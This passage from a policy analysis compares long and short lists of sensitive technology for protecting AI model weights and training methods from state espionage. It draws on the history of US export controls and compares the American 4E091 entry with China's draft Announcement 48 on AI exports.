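The example deducts half a unit per entry, which probably understates the drawbacks of long lists. The largest drawback it omits is slower research. Each restriction prevents some people from discussing an item, and researchers often need to combine ideas from several parts of a project. Going from four compartments to ten raises the number of boundaries between them from six to 45.

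A rough calculation shows when restrictions are worth the delay they cause. If a rival steals a year's worth of algorithmic insights, it gains all of that year's progress in methods. Slowing the research by 10 per cent certainly loses a tenth of that progress, so the restrictions are worthwhile only if they cut the chance of such a theft by more than 10 percentage points. They could easily do so for the few best techniques, but this seems unlikely for the two-hundredth entry on a register.

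The evidence on the size of the delay is expert opinion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even protection against criminals and insiders would noticeably limit daily work, and that protection against states would change how a company operates. Their workshop participants disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the burden, but did not generally dispute the burden itself or the need for protection.

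Strict rules can also make it harder for a company to hire. Someone who can publish, travel and work from home at one laboratory has little reason to join another that forbids all three, and researchers with the most offers are the most likely to go elsewhere. This is plausible, but there seem to be no public figures on how many people AI companies have lost this way.

Officials overclassify because they may be blamed for the theft of something they left off a list, while nobody traces a delayed project back to the official who added an unnecessary entry. The best evidence in this literature comes from American counter-terrorism grants. Bier describes a programme meant to fund the largest and most threatened cities. Its list grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. An official in a rural county, funded through a different grant, complained that the county had received equipment that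 it would not use and that Seattle could have used. Later lists of sensitive technology came under similar pressure.

A long list can also make people careless. Staff who handle a few secrets can remember what they are, but if half the documents in a company carry the same warning, people stop noticing it. Nobody seems to have measured this at an AI company either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did find that several routes to stealing insights, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, are open even to amateurs and work mainly because of the defender's own lapses. In the example, suppose the four-asset list makes staff a little sloppier, so that the chance of theft becomes exp(−0.4e) instead of exp(−0.5e). The thief's best option then rises from 23 to 28, close to the 30 with a list of two.

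### What narrowness costs

The main drawback of a short list is displacement, in which attackers turn to assets that are not on it. There is good evidence of this in terrorism. As government and military sites became harder to attack, terrorists turned more to businesses and private individuals. The evidence applies only partly to spies, because an intelligence service may have orders to obtain one particular thing, while a terrorist who wants publicity can accept many different targets. Some displacement is still likely, because a state that wants to build better AI has more than one way to do it.

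Protecting only assets above a threshold can also shift attacks to those just below it. Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is affordable only for those of more than 100 storeys. If terrorists switch to buildings of 99 storeys, the public gains almost nothing, although the owners of the tallest buildings are safer. A threshold of training computation would likewise achieve little if the models just below it are nearly as good as those above it.

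A spy can also move to another company. Suppose the company in the example lists two assets, leaving a best theft worth 30, and a competitor has something unprotected worth 35. The spy will target the competitor, so the first company has no reason to list a third asset, but the country still suffers a theft. The competitor then has a reason to add protection, which may send the spy back to the first company. Bier found that separate defenders in such a race spend more in total than a single decision-maker would, because part of each defender's spending only diverts the attacker to someone else. AI companies also have a reason to spend less, because each bears only part of its country's loss when a foreign state catches up.

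A narrow list can also help a spy if it leaks. A register that names twelve techniques out of several hundred would save the spy much of the work of finding out which ones matter. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) analyses a related problem, in which the defender knows which sites are weak and the attacker doesn't. Extra spending on a weak site makes an attack less likely to succeed but may also reveal the weakness. When weak sites are no easier to improve than strong ones, secrecy usually matters more, and the defender does best to allocate resources as if it didn't know which sites were weak. The same reasoning favours a broad public category over a precise one whenever the precise wording would tell a spy something new. It doesn't apply to the weights of frontier models, because every intelligence service already knows that they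 are valuable.

### Where the model misleads

The example assumes that the company knows what each asset is worth to the thief. Bier and Gutfraind show how much a wrong guess can hurt the defender. Suppose three assets are worth 10, 5 and 1 to the defender but 1, 10 and 5 to the attacker, and the defender can guard only one. If it guards the first, which it values most, the attacker takes the second and the defender keeps 11 out of 16. If it guards the second, the attacker takes the third and the defender keeps 15. An AI company might make this mistake by guarding the code behind its best-selling product while a foreign intelligence service tries to steal its methods for training models on fewer chips.

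Uncertainty about the assets' values is a reason to spread effort more widely. Suppose the fourth asset in the worked example is actually worth 60 to the thief. The three-asset list leaves it exposed, so the thief gets 60. If the company had listed all four assets and split its 6 units evenly, each theft would have a 47 per cent chance of success and the thief's best option would be worth 47. But if the original values were right, the even split still leaves the thief with 47, compared with 21 under the three-asset list. An owner with good intelligence about what foreign services want can therefore use a shorter list than one who is guessing.

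Defences that protect every asset at once, such as staff vetting and up-to-date software, weaken the case for any list. The worked example leaves them out and assumes the company buys protection for one asset at a time. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) covers such measures as a separate case, using the examples of border defence and intelligence work. Suppose the company can buy a shared measure that covers all four assets but is half as effective per unit as guarding a single one. If it spends its 8 units on that and lists nothing, the thief's best option is worth about 14, which is lower than under any list in the table. If the measure is only a third as effective, the figure is 26 and the three-asset list is better. A sensible company will buy the cheap shared measures first and then use the list to decide which assets get more protection.

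The model also assumes that the thief can see the defences. According to Bier, this usually helps the defender, who could announce the plan it would have followed in secret, and may do better by announcing one that steers the attacker towards less harmful targets. But secrecy is sometimes better. Air marshals can't be on every flight, so it is better to hide which flights carry them. A company with one team of investigators can also inspect projects at random. Secrecy helps too when the thief doesn't know which files are valuable, and decoys can add to the confusion. Where hidden measures work, an unlisted asset is less exposed than the example assumes, because the thief can't be sure that it is undefended.

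Finally, the example assumes that the thief tries equally hard whatever the company does. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* lets the attacker choose how much effort to make, and finds that stronger defences can increase or reduce that effort. A state that badly wants a particular model may respond to better protection by assigning more people to the operation, and the formula would then underestimate the chance of theft for the assets at the top of the list.

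## How long and short lists have fared since the 1970s

The United States government has drawn up lists of sensitive technology for decades, and their history helps test the theory. But most of these lists were for export control, so they are better evidence of whether officials could use a list than of whether it stopped spies.

### Know-how before products

In the 1970s the United States and its allies limited sales to Communist countries mainly by listing products. The Defense Department asked a task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, to review this system. The resulting Defense Science Board report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), became known as the Bucy report.

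Four groups of specialists studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics. All four concluded that knowing how to design and make a product mattered far more than the product itself. A buyer could rarely work out current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart. But once a country had learned those methods, it could build on them, and nobody could take them back.

The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, came first, and trade exhibits came last. Yet officials seemed to give every licence application the same attention, and more than 200 arrived each day. The task force complained that the American control list was "still too long" and wanted drastic cuts to the list that the allies shared. It accepted that these cuts would let some undesirable technology through, because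 they would give officials time for the "few, more dangerous transactions".

Bucy's task force therefore wanted a narrow list of products and strict control of know-how, but it never wrote the list. It was told to identify every technology that needed the most protection, but it studied four industries and left the rest to the Defense Department.

Model weights don't fit Bucy's ranking well. They are a finished product, but a thief can copy them onto as many machines as it owns and train them further, which nobody could do with a jet engine, so they belong nearer the top of a list than Bucy would have put a product. The task force also thought know-how was unlikely to leak by accident, because passing it on took years of contact. This is probably still true of knowing how to run a whole training operation, but not of a training technique that can be explained in a few sentences.

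The task force's distinction between steady improvements and "revolutionary" advances applies better to AI, where a few changes produced most of the past progress. Rivals catch up on steady improvements whatever the controls, so restricting those improvements only delays them. A revolutionary advance deserves the strictest protection, and it is easier to protect at first because few people understand it. However, the task force assumed that the owner would recognise such an advance as valuable, which Google may not have done with the transformer.

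### A list of 700 pages

Congress took up Bucy's idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which required the Defense Department to produce what became the Militarily Critical Technologies List (MCTL). Borrowing Bucy's language, the act told the department to consider "arrays of design and manufacturing know-how" and "keystone" equipment, meaning the special machines that complete a production line. But the list was long, running to about 700 pages by 1982, two years after the department first published it. The focus on know-how may have made it longer, because know-how has to be described process by process, while a product already has a name and a specification.

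The MCTL was meant mainly to guide decisions on export licences, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that it hardly ever did. Officials at the Commerce and State departments were already complaining in 1982 that the list was not specific enough for daily use. According to GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006), nine of the list's 20 sections had gone ten years without an update, although the target was an update every four years. Volunteers wrote the updates, and more than a third of the officials who had to check them said they lacked the expertise. The programme counted officials who sent no comments within 30 days as agreeing. The Air Force had told its staff in 1996 not to use the list for export decisions.

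Other offices made lists of their own. One had a "Top Ten" of emerging technologies, and another counted more than 1,400 critical ones.

After the 2006 audit, the Defense Department doubled the programme's budget to $4 million a year and updated each section at least once. By then the list had more than 500 datasheets, each describing one type of technology, so the budget came to less than $8,000 a year for each. GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) reports that funding later fell to about $1.5 million and that the department stopped updating the list in 2011. Export officials told the auditors that this had not hindered their work. They relied on their own experts instead, including 50 engineers in the Defense Department's export control office.

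It is hard to tell how much of this failure came from breadth and how much from neglect. A shorter list would have been easier to keep current. But officials also found the entries too vague, and shortening the list would not have fixed that. Some said more exact entries would have forced the department to classify all or part of the list, and many exporters could not have read the classified entries.

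The MCTL did have some willing users. The Defense Security Service, which tracks attempts to steal American defence technology, used the list to identify what foreign buyers and spies were after and how their targets were connected. It needed the broad descriptions and didn't use precise thresholds. When the updates stopped, it looked for a replacement, found nothing suitable and planned to write its own. This experience matters more for espionage than the export officials' complaints, because an agency watching for foreign interest needs wide categories, or it may miss interest in something nobody has listed yet.

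The same division of labour would work for AI, with broad categories for spotting what spies want and precise entries for restricting access. But an AI list would go out of date even faster than most of the MCTL did. After the 2006 audit, the department aimed to update every section every two years, and it missed that target too. If algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, a threshold in FLOP could be badly wrong before its first scheduled review.

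### Strict control of a few areas

The Reagan administration wanted a longer MCTL. In July 1982, the Congressional Research Service (1982) described a package of proposals that included expanding the list and persuading universities to reduce Soviet access to their research. That autumn, a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, gave the opposite advice in the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

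Corson's panel heard secret briefings on what the Soviet Union had obtained and agreed that a serious leak of technology existed. But among the critical losses it examined, it saw no documented case caused directly by open scientific communication. More of the significant losses came from legal purchases, espionage, illegal trade and resale through other countries.

The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all of these conditions:

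- The technology is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any other source is a friendly country with equally secure controls.

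Few technologies pass all four tests. The National Academy of Sciences panel gave the example of aerodynamic design, which had obvious military uses but was changing too slowly to qualify. Research on monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made antibodies that all bind to the same target) moved quickly but seemed to have no significant military use. Part of microelectronics qualified. For unclassified work of that kind, the panel would let the government bar citizens of certain countries from a project. The government could also take 60 days to suggest changes to a manuscript, but could not require them. The panel wanted the few real secrets "classified strictly and guarded carefully".

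The National Academy of Sciences panel also called for "drastic streamlining" of the MCTL. It would have removed, among other items, components of sensitive devices that were not sensitive by themselves. By the same reasoning, a list of AI assets could leave out parts of a training recipe that are useless alone. Years later, after a defence official asked for principles to guide the MCTL, the National Academies' *Principles to Underpin the Militarily Critical Technologies List (MCTL)* repeated the call for restraint. Its first principle was "Justify and limit each restriction".

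The panel preferred a short list because of a strategy it called "security by accomplishment", in which the United States would stay ahead by inventing faster than its rivals. This required scientists to exchange ideas freely. The panel also warned that if Washington closed the leaks at home, third countries might become "much more attractive targets".

The panel's instructions had listed AI among the fields it might examine, and its four conditions still work reasonably well when applied to China instead of the Soviet Union. They would exclude language models as a field, because Chinese companies also build them, but could include an unpublished method that makes training much cheaper, if no Chinese laboratory has found it. The result would be a short list of specific techniques.

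The panel's argument for openness is harder to apply to AI. The National Academy of Sciences explained in the preface that the study set aside industry's commercial secrets and that its conclusions concentrated on government-funded research. University scientists expect to publish, but leading AI companies already hide many of their best methods from each other. Protecting those methods from spies therefore sacrifices less scientific exchange than it would have at a university in 1982.

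### The directive that kept research open

Much of the panel's advice became policy in the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as NSDD-189. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The results of such research, when federally funded, were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Before awarding a grant, the funding agency was to decide whether national security required control and, if so, classify the work. The directive did not mention the panel's milder limits, so in principle most research was either open or classified.

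Scientists were generally pleased with the directive. A comment in *Physics Today*, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called it a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was warier and found a loophole in the text. Two decades later, the Congressional Research Service (2006) still described the policy as current, and noted that export rules exempted fundamental research as long as the government did not review the results before publication.

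NSDD-189 has little bearing on AI companies. Its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and industrial development, which include most frontier AI work, so it doesn't guarantee that a company's research will stay open. A company that takes no federal grant also has no grant conditions to obey. American officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, controls or has commissioned. The government could impose a short, strict list on research it paid for, but a private company is left to do most of the work of protecting its own weights and training methods.

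### From the whole of AI to one kind of program

By 2018 many in Congress worried that export lists were missing new commercial technologies that China could use. That year's Export Control Reform Act required the Commerce Department and other agencies to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and to control them. The agencies had to consider how far other countries had developed each technology, how controls would affect American research, and whether the controls would work.

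BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, started with 14 very broad categories of technology, on which it asked for public comment in November 2018. Under AI it suggested neural networks, computer vision, speech processing, natural language processing, planning and specialised chips, among others, which together made up most of AI. These were only topics for discussion, but a licence requirement for all natural language processing would have covered translation apps and spam filters.

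The result was extremely narrow. In January 2020 BIS controlled a single AI item, software for training a neural network to find objects in satellite images and similar data. The rule covered a program only if it had a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, standardised those examples for scale, colour and rotation, trained the network on them, and used the network to find the object in other images.

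Exporters could easily tell whether the satellite entry applied to them, and few had to worry about it. But four months later OpenAI described GPT-3, the language model that set the pattern for later chatbots, and the entry did not cover it. The broad category from 2018 would have covered GPT-3, along with much harmless software. BIS did not add an entry for model weights until 2025 and has since removed that entry.

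Critics mostly complained about the delay. In 2021 the staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argued that the Commerce Department had failed to do what the law required. The department preferred to act with allies, since a control applied by one country achieves little if buyers can go elsewhere. Many of the other emerging technologies it added to its list came from agreements with allies, which take time. In 2022 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to stop sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational", because choosing between the labels was causing delay.

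This episode applies directly to AI software, and it suggests that a list can fail by being either too broad or too narrow. In 2018, officials could name the field but could not say which part of it mattered. When they did define something exactly, they chose an application they already understood.

### A yard that kept growing

In the autumn of 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, described American technology policy as "small yard, high fence". The government would choose a few technologies critical to national security and put strong barriers around them. The first major example was the October 2022 controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

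Some critics think the "small yard" of controlled technologies never stayed small. Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, notes that US officials described biotechnology and green technology, as well as computing, as national security concerns. The government has also restricted exports to more than a thousand additional Chinese firms since 2022. Even the first chip rules were broader than they sounded, because they treated 16- and 14-nanometre logic chips as advanced when leading manufacturers had already moved on to 7 and 5 nanometres. Triolo sees no clear gain in security to justify American companies' lost sales or China's retaliation, which included licence requirements on seven rare earth elements in April 2025. Triolo works for a firm that advises companies on China, so the emphasis on costs to business is unsurprising, but the growth of the controls is documented.

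Other critics say the controls were too narrow, and they can point to the chips Nvidia designed to avoid them. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if both its processing power and the speed of its links to other chips exceeded set limits. Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling to China. BIS closed this gap a year later, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of the modified chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. Triolo explains that officials came to see that the H20 was very good at running finished models, and in April 2025 the Trump administration began to require licences for it too.

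The export controls expanded partly because they had been too narrow. Each time BIS set a measurable threshold, Nvidia found a useful product to sell just below it. This is good evidence that buyers and sellers adjust to a threshold, but it comes from lawful trade, where Nvidia studied the rule in order to comply with it. A spy doesn't care whether an asset is legal to export, and has a reason to target assets just below the threshold only if the owner's protection stops there.

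Chip controls also depend on physical facts that don't apply to software. Few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, officials can count shipments, and a buyer who needs a thousand chips has to obtain all of them, whereas a thief needs only one copy of a model. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* similarly contrasts controls on chipmaking equipment, which still cause delays, with openly released models, which spread regardless because anyone can download them. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models. Strict protection is still possible for unpublished weights, but it has to cover every copy.

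### Doubts about lists as such

The National Academies report *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022) went further and questioned whether the government should start with a list at all. It concluded that the United States could no longer rely mainly on restricting narrow areas of technology. That approach had assumed that America led in most fields and that military technology was fairly separate from commercial technology. By 2022 private companies were driving research in fields such as AI, and other countries had strong laboratories. Many products also depended on shared platforms, such as operating systems and the internet, which no government could restrict without hurting its own side.

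The National Academies committee wanted officials to begin with threats, working out who was trying to use a technology against American interests and how. They would then choose a response to match and review the decision regularly. The committee reserved ordinary restrictions for "a very limited set of technologies", such as those used mainly for national security. Like Corson's panel forty years earlier, it thought America's greatest advantage was being first to develop and deploy new technologies.

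The committee still asked officials to decide which technologies "must, should, or cannot be protected", which would produce a list. But officials would start from the adversary's plans and abilities as well as the technology.

The committee's doubts apply to some AI assets more than others. They are strongest for published methods and shared open-source software, which American and Chinese developers both use. They are much weaker for the weights of a frontier model, which are a single file that one company owns and a rival can't cheaply recreate. Unpublished training methods are a harder case, because a company can keep them secret for a while but can't stop a competitor from finding them independently. Being first also gives less protection than it did with jet engines or chips, because a spy who copies the weights doesn't need to learn how to manufacture anything.

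The advice to start with the adversary is still sound for AI. Someone who drew up a list by looking only at the technology could easily miss how much a rival short of chips would want methods that save computing power, and so rank those methods too low.

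## Writing a narrow legal entry for AI models

Officials who want to protect their country's best AI need a legal definition that a lawyer can apply to a particular file. Two governments have tried to write one for frontier models. In January 2025 the United States added entry 4E091 to its Commerce Control List, the register of goods, software and know-how that may need an export licence. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, which contains a draft list. Both texts use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but they differ on which assets they cover, what they exempt and which transfers need permission.

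### Which assets to name

The American entry covered only model weights. BIS explained in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that basic architectures and supporting code were often already public, or that a rival could reverse-engineer them more easily than it could train new weights. A thief could also copy weights and send them anywhere in the world at once. Congress had told BIS to concentrate on "core technologies" that could seriously threaten national security, and BIS wanted to leave the vast majority of AI alone.

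This reasoning is sound for ordinary architectures and code but much weaker for unpublished training methods, which the entry left out. A rival can't download these methods and may take years to find them.

China's draft entry on large models covers more. According to ChinaTalk (2026), it names the weights, key checkpoints, underlying source code, architecture design, and the technology for training optimisation and inference acceleration (making a finished model run faster). The longer list suits China's industry because most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so an entry that covered only weights would protect very little of what they keep secret. But the list doesn't name the data pipeline. A lawyer might argue that source code or training optimisation covers some of it, though a set of rules for choosing web pages isn't obviously either.

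The large-model entry is one of 23 on AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six proposed bans and 17 proposed licence requirements. The bans depend mostly on a technology's purpose and include AI-assisted cyberattack, the generation and mutation of malicious code, and certain AI agents for highly sensitive settings such as defence and critical infrastructure. Software that helps find security flaws, which defenders need as much as attackers do, would require a licence instead.

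Another ban covers models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive legal class of data. Models trained on the next class down, "important data", would need a licence. The Straits Times described the size and ranking tests as conditions on the important-data rule, but the law firm reads them as a separate entry, and a model can fall under either. The important-data rule exempts models in which such data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total, if they also meet several safety conditions. For a training set of 30 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 30 billion tokens, or more than 20 billion words.

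### Which models count

Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the American entry's only test was whether a model's training, including any later fine-tuning, had used 10^26 operations. BIS didn't think any existing model had reached that level, but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

China's draft has three tests, and a model has to meet only one of them:

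- Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability is at a "global leading" level, which the draft explains as a place in the world's top ten.

The first test's threshold of 10^26 FLOP comes from abroad. ChinaTalk points out that the same number appeared in a 2023 Biden executive order and later in a California law, and that China's commerce ministry acknowledged consulting international practice. The threshold suits American companies better than Chinese ones, which have fewer chips. As of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it, and the largest Chinese training runs were at about a fifth of that level. For now, whether the draft covers a Chinese model depends on the other two tests.

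### What to exempt

Neither government wanted to control what anyone can already download. The American entry excluded published weights. In answers to reporters, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Chinese ministry promised to leave out technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

The American rule stated that its conditions for data centres did not prevent a company from intentionally publishing weights, data or code. China's draft, by contrast, would require a company to get a licence before releasing a restricted model, though the ministry says approval would be automatic and almost immediate. The requirement would give Beijing a record of each restricted model before its release, and perhaps a chance to object.

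Mondaq describes two further exemptions in the American entry. One covered closed models built on published ones, as long as the extra training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. This was presumably because a thief could download most of such a model anyway. But 10^25 operations is half of what the largest known Chinese training runs have used in total. A company could do a great deal of secret post-training on a published model and stay within that limit, and post-training seems to have produced most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

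The other exemption covered any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one. This was sensible in principle, but the entry measured power by the number of operations used in training. Publishing a mediocre model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would have exempted every closed model trained with fewer, however good it was. An open model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would not have exempted closed models trained with 10^26, even if it outperformed them.

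### Which transfers need permission

The American entry required a licence to send covered weights to any country. BIS would normally refuse one unless the destination was one of 18 close partners, such as Japan, Germany and Britain. Companies based in those places or in the United States could also keep weights in many other countries without a licence if the storage met security conditions. According to the text reproduced by AGORA, American law also applied to weights produced abroad if the developer had used certain advanced chips that were themselves under American control.

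The test in China's draft is whether restricted technology moves out of the country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines would count. Installing it on the company's own cloud servers abroad would also count but would qualify for automatic approval. Letting foreigners use the model through an app or an API would not count, and the American rule placed no new limits on API access either.

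Buying a company can also transfer technology. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but Beijing forced the companies to undo the deal after an investment review. ChinaTalk reads Announcement 48 as turning that decision into a general rule, because a change to a foreign owner or controller now counts as an export. This matters for know-how because the buyer also gains the company's engineers, who have knowledge that was never written down.

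### Where the two texts stand

The United States never enforced its entry, 4E091, so nobody can tell from experience whether it would have worked. BIS announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the department called the policy behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. BIS deleted the entry 18 months after the announcement, on 19 November 2026, in a new regulation that said the old rule "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA reports in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

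The Commerce Control List now has no entry for model weights. Unpublished weights are still subject to the general export rules, including the catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items based on who will receive them or how they will be used. An American company would need a licence to send weights to a country under a general trade embargo, such as Iran, to most foreign companies on the Commerce Department's restricted list, or to a Chinese military intelligence agency. It probably wouldn't need one for an ordinary Chinese company. The department can also act against a particular model. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's 深圳市商务发展促进中心, reports that it did so with Anthropic's in June 2026 and withdrew the order within weeks.

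The November regulation concentrates on chips instead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The limit equals roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. This makes it harder to train a frontier model, which reduces the value of stolen training methods, but it does little to stop a state from running stolen weights. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold it. Running the model takes more memory, but a state could still do it with far fewer than 750 chips.

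China's draft is still a proposal. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) gives the comment period as 16 October to 15 November 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Only the duty to register exports is in force. It also covers exports that were already under way when the announcement came out. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the draft list, and tell the ministry who will receive it and for what purpose. The resulting database would be useful to a foreign intelligence service, so it needs strong protection too.

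### Kimi K3 under both texts

Whether a legal entry covers Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, depends heavily on how the entry is drafted. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, lists K3 as one of four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters. But if the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, K3 used at most about a fifth of the training compute that the American entry required.

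K3 would therefore have fallen outside 4E091 even while its weights were secret. If Moonshot trained it on the listed chips, American law could in principle have applied to it, but the compute test would still have excluded it. Publishing the weights would have excluded it on separate grounds.

Under China's draft, K3 meets the size test. While the model is secret, all the named assets are restricted. Publication lifts the restriction on the final weights and most of the architecture, which people need to know to run the weights. The training code, the unpublished methods and any important checkpoints that Moonshot has kept back remain restricted.

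The middle column of the table covers a hypothetical K3 that used more than 10^26 FLOP and stayed secret. This case separates the effect of the threshold from the effect of naming only weights.

| Asset | Real K3, American entry | Larger secret K3, American entry | Real K3 after publication, Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Not covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Unreleased checkpoints | Not covered | Covered if saved after 10^26 FLOP | Covered if "key" |
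| Training code | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Architecture | Not covered | Not covered | Mostly exempt |
| Training methods | Not covered | Not covered | Covered unless published |
| Methods for running it faster | Not covered | Not covered | Covered unless published |
| Data pipeline | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear |

On a plain reading, an entry with a compute threshold can miss a checkpoint that is almost as good as the finished model. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.05 × 10^26 operations and saves a copy when the run is 95 per cent complete. That copy has used 0.9975 × 10^26 operations, which is just below the threshold. A careful drafter would cover every checkpoint from any run that the company expects to exceed the threshold.

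When a model's owner has already published it, a spy would still want the methods behind the weights, and the Chinese draft is the better match for those. But the draft doesn't force Moonshot to keep the methods secret. The company could also publish its training code with an automatic licence, and the code would then be exempt.

### Compute, size, rank and capability

A third official text classifies models by ability instead. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision. CRS's *Controlling Advanced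 Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for the definition.

The order sets up a voluntary process, not an export control. Developers can choose to have a model assessed, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order's own terms, this section doesn't authorize a compulsory licensing system. The order mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft as a general aim, but designation doesn't require a developer to guard its weights any better. The benchmark is still a useful example of a fourth kind of test.

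| Test | Catches | Misses | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Models that were expensive to train, even if unreleased | Efficient models that are just as good | Build on someone else's published model |
| Number of parameters | Very large models that use little compute | Smaller models that are just as good | Build one slightly below the limit |
| World ranking | Leading models of any size, and some weaker but popular ones | Models that nobody has tested publicly | Stay off the leaderboards |
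| Classified cyber benchmark | Models that are good at hacking, however their makers built them | Models valuable for other reasons | Decline to take part |

Compute is a good measure when a drafter needs an early answer, because a company can estimate it before training begins and protect the run from the first day. But training compute also depends on a model's design. Many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes each token. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. Another model on ChinaTalk's list, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active at a time, judging by its name. By this rule, it would reach 10^26 FLOP only after about 175 trillion tokens, while a model of the same size that used all its parameters for each token would get there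 after about 7 trillion. A threshold based on compute alone could therefore miss the first model and catch the second, even if the first were better.

The size test fixes that problem and is easy to check, because anyone with the file can count the parameters. But developers choose the number, and ChinaTalk warns that companies might aim just below 2 trillion. If 1.9 trillion parameters work nearly as well, companies would lose little by staying under the limit. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers had no model above 2 trillion in October 2026, but all had one near or above a trillion. ChinaTalk also says the rule gives companies a reason to publish larger models before it becomes final, because published technology would then be exempt.

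Ranking keeps the rule current, because older models drop out of the top ten as better ones appear, without officials having to amend anything. But China's draft accepts a top-ten place on overall performance, specialised skills, number of calls worldwide, safety, training efficiency or other measures, and it doesn't specify whose rankings count. Even if there were only one ranking for each of the five named measures, as many as 50 models could qualify. A cheap model with many users might need a licence while a better one with few users didn't. An owner's legal position could also change overnight because a competitor released a new model.

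The greater weakness for protection against spies is that public rankings leave out secret models. The newest unreleased model is usually the one most worth stealing, but it has no public score and no users. Suppose a Chinese company has the country's best model, which has 1.9 trillion parameters and used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. None of the draft's three tests cover the model until the company releases it or lets outsiders test it. A company could close this gap in its own register by ranking the model on internal tests, but an export official would have to trust the company's results.

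A capability test comes closest to measuring what the government cares about. A small model that can break into well-defended networks is dangerous to lose, regardless of what it cost to train. Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just under the limit, but it also means that developers can't be sure in advance which models will qualify. The test needs a working model, so someone could steal the weights before the model is labeled, which may take weeks or months. And because the American benchmark measures only cyber ability, it could miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but exceptionally good at designing other AI systems, even though a rival state might want that model more than one that is good at hacking.

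Compute is the most useful of these tests during training, and capability is the most useful afterwards. Covering any model that meets at least one test, as China does with its three, makes avoidance harder because a developer has to stay under every limit at once. It also covers more models that don't need protection. A drafter can accept that more easily for a duty to register, which requires some paperwork from a company, than for a ban.

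### A licence doesn't stop a thief

These rules govern what honest owners may do. An intelligence officer who breaks into a company's network will ignore any requirement to get permission, so even a perfectly drafted entry would not by itself protect the company's files.

The law can still help indirectly. The extra criminal charge may deter an employee who is tempted to sell weights abroad, though probably not an agent who plans to leave the country. A licence requirement can also reduce the number of places where copies exist, which leaves fewer targets for theft. BIS made this argument in 2025, writing that every export of an advanced model increased the risk of theft, even if the recipient was a trusted company in an allied country.

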